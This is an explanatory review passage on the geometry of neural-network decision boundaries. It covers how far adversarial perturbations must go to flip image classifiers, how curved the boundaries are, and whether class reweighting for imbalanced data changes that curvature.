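The network that Fawzi and colleagues studied is evidently sensitive in the directions where its boundary curves. They found 200 directions in which the boundary was strongly curved near many different images. A random perturbation had a quarter of its length in the space spanned by these directions, while adversarial perturbations had 60% to 64%. Random noise inside this space also caused many more errors than noise outside it. But this correlation could arise because the network's logits change quickly in those directions, which would affect both slope and curvature.

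The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Their method first looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. It then looks for the smallest one at a right angle to the first, then for the smallest at a right angle to both, and so on up to 50 directions. Each search minimises

$$\frac{1}{L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta)}+k\,\|\delta\|,$$

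where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and the method adjusts $k$ during the search. The perturbed image must have valid pixel values and a wrong predicted class. Since the searches are approximate, the distances they give are upper limits.

Paiton and colleagues applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many of the 100 images a ResNet-50 still classified correctly after perturbations of different $\ell_2$ lengths.

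| Training and direction | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nearest direction | 54 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, tenth direction | 88 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, nearest direction | 95 | 88 | 72 | 40 |
| Adversarial, tenth direction | 100 | 100 | 96 | 81 |

Adversarial training clearly moved the boundary farther away, although one sentence in the paper's abstract could suggest the opposite. Even the tenth perturbation changed the ordinary network's answer on every image at a length of 0.5, so that network was vulnerable in many independent directions. Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between them. They take this as evidence against theories in which adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

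They measured curvature for 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the calculation would give zero almost everywhere, and they instead trained versions with a smooth activation function. At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The ordinary network's average curvature tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more in the directions that attacks had found than in random ones.

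Whether a network received ordinary or adversarial training had a much larger effect on distance and curvature than its architecture or its accuracy on clean images. However, the comparison covered only two designs, both residual networks, with one training run of each version on CIFAR-10, and the curvature results for the larger design came from ten images. Results were similar across five runs on MNIST. The finding concerns only these two training methods, so it does not imply that class weights have a comparable effect.

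Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, after testing them on spheres of radius $r$, where the correct curvature is $1/r$. For at least one formula, the problem is probably minor. Its average error in $n$ dimensions was always $1/(nr)$, exactly what one surplus zero in the list of curvatures would cause. With 3,072 colour values, an extra zero would hardly change the average. Another formula had far larger errors, perhaps because its printed version omits the step that scales the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the formula in that form too, so the sign of the curvature they report is more reliable than its exact size.

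Because adversarial training increases distance and reduces curvature at the same time, none of these measurements can show that one caused the other.

### A shift of the boundary and a change in its shape

In the linear model of Wang and colleagues, a class weight moves the boundary towards the majority class. This changes the distances between the examples and the boundary, but the boundary stays flat, so curvature cannot explain any of the effect of reweighting in this model.

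In a curved model, it is harder to separate a shift of the boundary from a change in its shape. Suppose the horse logit minus the cat logit is $4-\|x\|^2$, so the boundary is a circle of radius 2 with the horses inside. Full-strength logit adjustment for a 100-to-1 imbalance only adds 4.6 to this difference.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the boundary | 2 | 2.93 |
| Curvature of the boundary | 0.50 | 0.34 |
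| Distance for a horse at the centre | 2 | 2.93 |
| Distance for a cat 4 from the centre | 2 | 1.07 |

One constant moved the boundary farther from the horse and also made it flatter. The lower curvature did not itself make the horse safer, and the model uses the same features as before. If a class weight flattened a real network's boundary near horses, this alone would not show that training had changed more than an offset.

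*Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2019) explains that the boundary between two classes is always flat in the network's feature space, and that its position depends on the lengths of the two classes' weight vectors. Rescaling these vectors to correct for class size rotates the flat boundary, but the corresponding boundary in image space can be curved, and its curvature can change as well. The earlier comparison, in which an offset makes the unweighted network predict "horse" as often as the weighted one, would therefore be needed for curvature as well as distance.

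### Curvature after reweighting

No published study seems to have measured the curvature of the decision boundary in input space after class weights, re-sampling or class-specific margins. It is therefore an open question whether reweighting makes the boundary more curved, and whether this makes it easier to cross.

The closest experiment measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, rather than the curvature of the decision boundary. In *Escaping Saddle Points for Effective Generalization on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) trained networks on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and applied class weights from epoch 160. For the largest class, with 5,000 images, training ended near a minimum of the loss. For a class with 83 images, it ended near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In some of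 the smaller classes, the downward curvature appeared only after the weights were applied. This suggests that class weights can affect the curvature of the loss for rare classes, but adversarial perturbations change the image rather than the parameters, and the result doesn't give the distance to the boundary.

*Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) studies the curvature of the surfaces that each class's images form in feature space, and finds that classes with more curved surfaces tend to have lower accuracy. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) also measures curvature inside networks, and finds that stronger adversarial training reduces it, while higher test accuracy does not predict a reduction. Neither paper measures the curvature of the boundary between classes.

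Work on memorisation gives some reason to expect an effect in input space. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, averaged the curvature of the loss around each training image over training. Images with high curvature were often unusual, mislabelled or ambiguous, and the averages agreed closely with an independent measure of memorisation. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) shows the same pattern on ImageNet, where images with the lowest curvature were typical members of their classes.

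If large weights or repeated sampling make a network memorise its 50 photographs of horses, the loss around those photographs might become more curved. But an unusual photograph can belong to a large class, and neither study varied class weights. A test would have to measure the boundary's curvature around new photographs of horses as well as the training ones. It would also have to report the slope of the loss and the distance to the boundary, because a steeper loss could make the horses look more vulnerable even if the boundary's shape hadn't changed.
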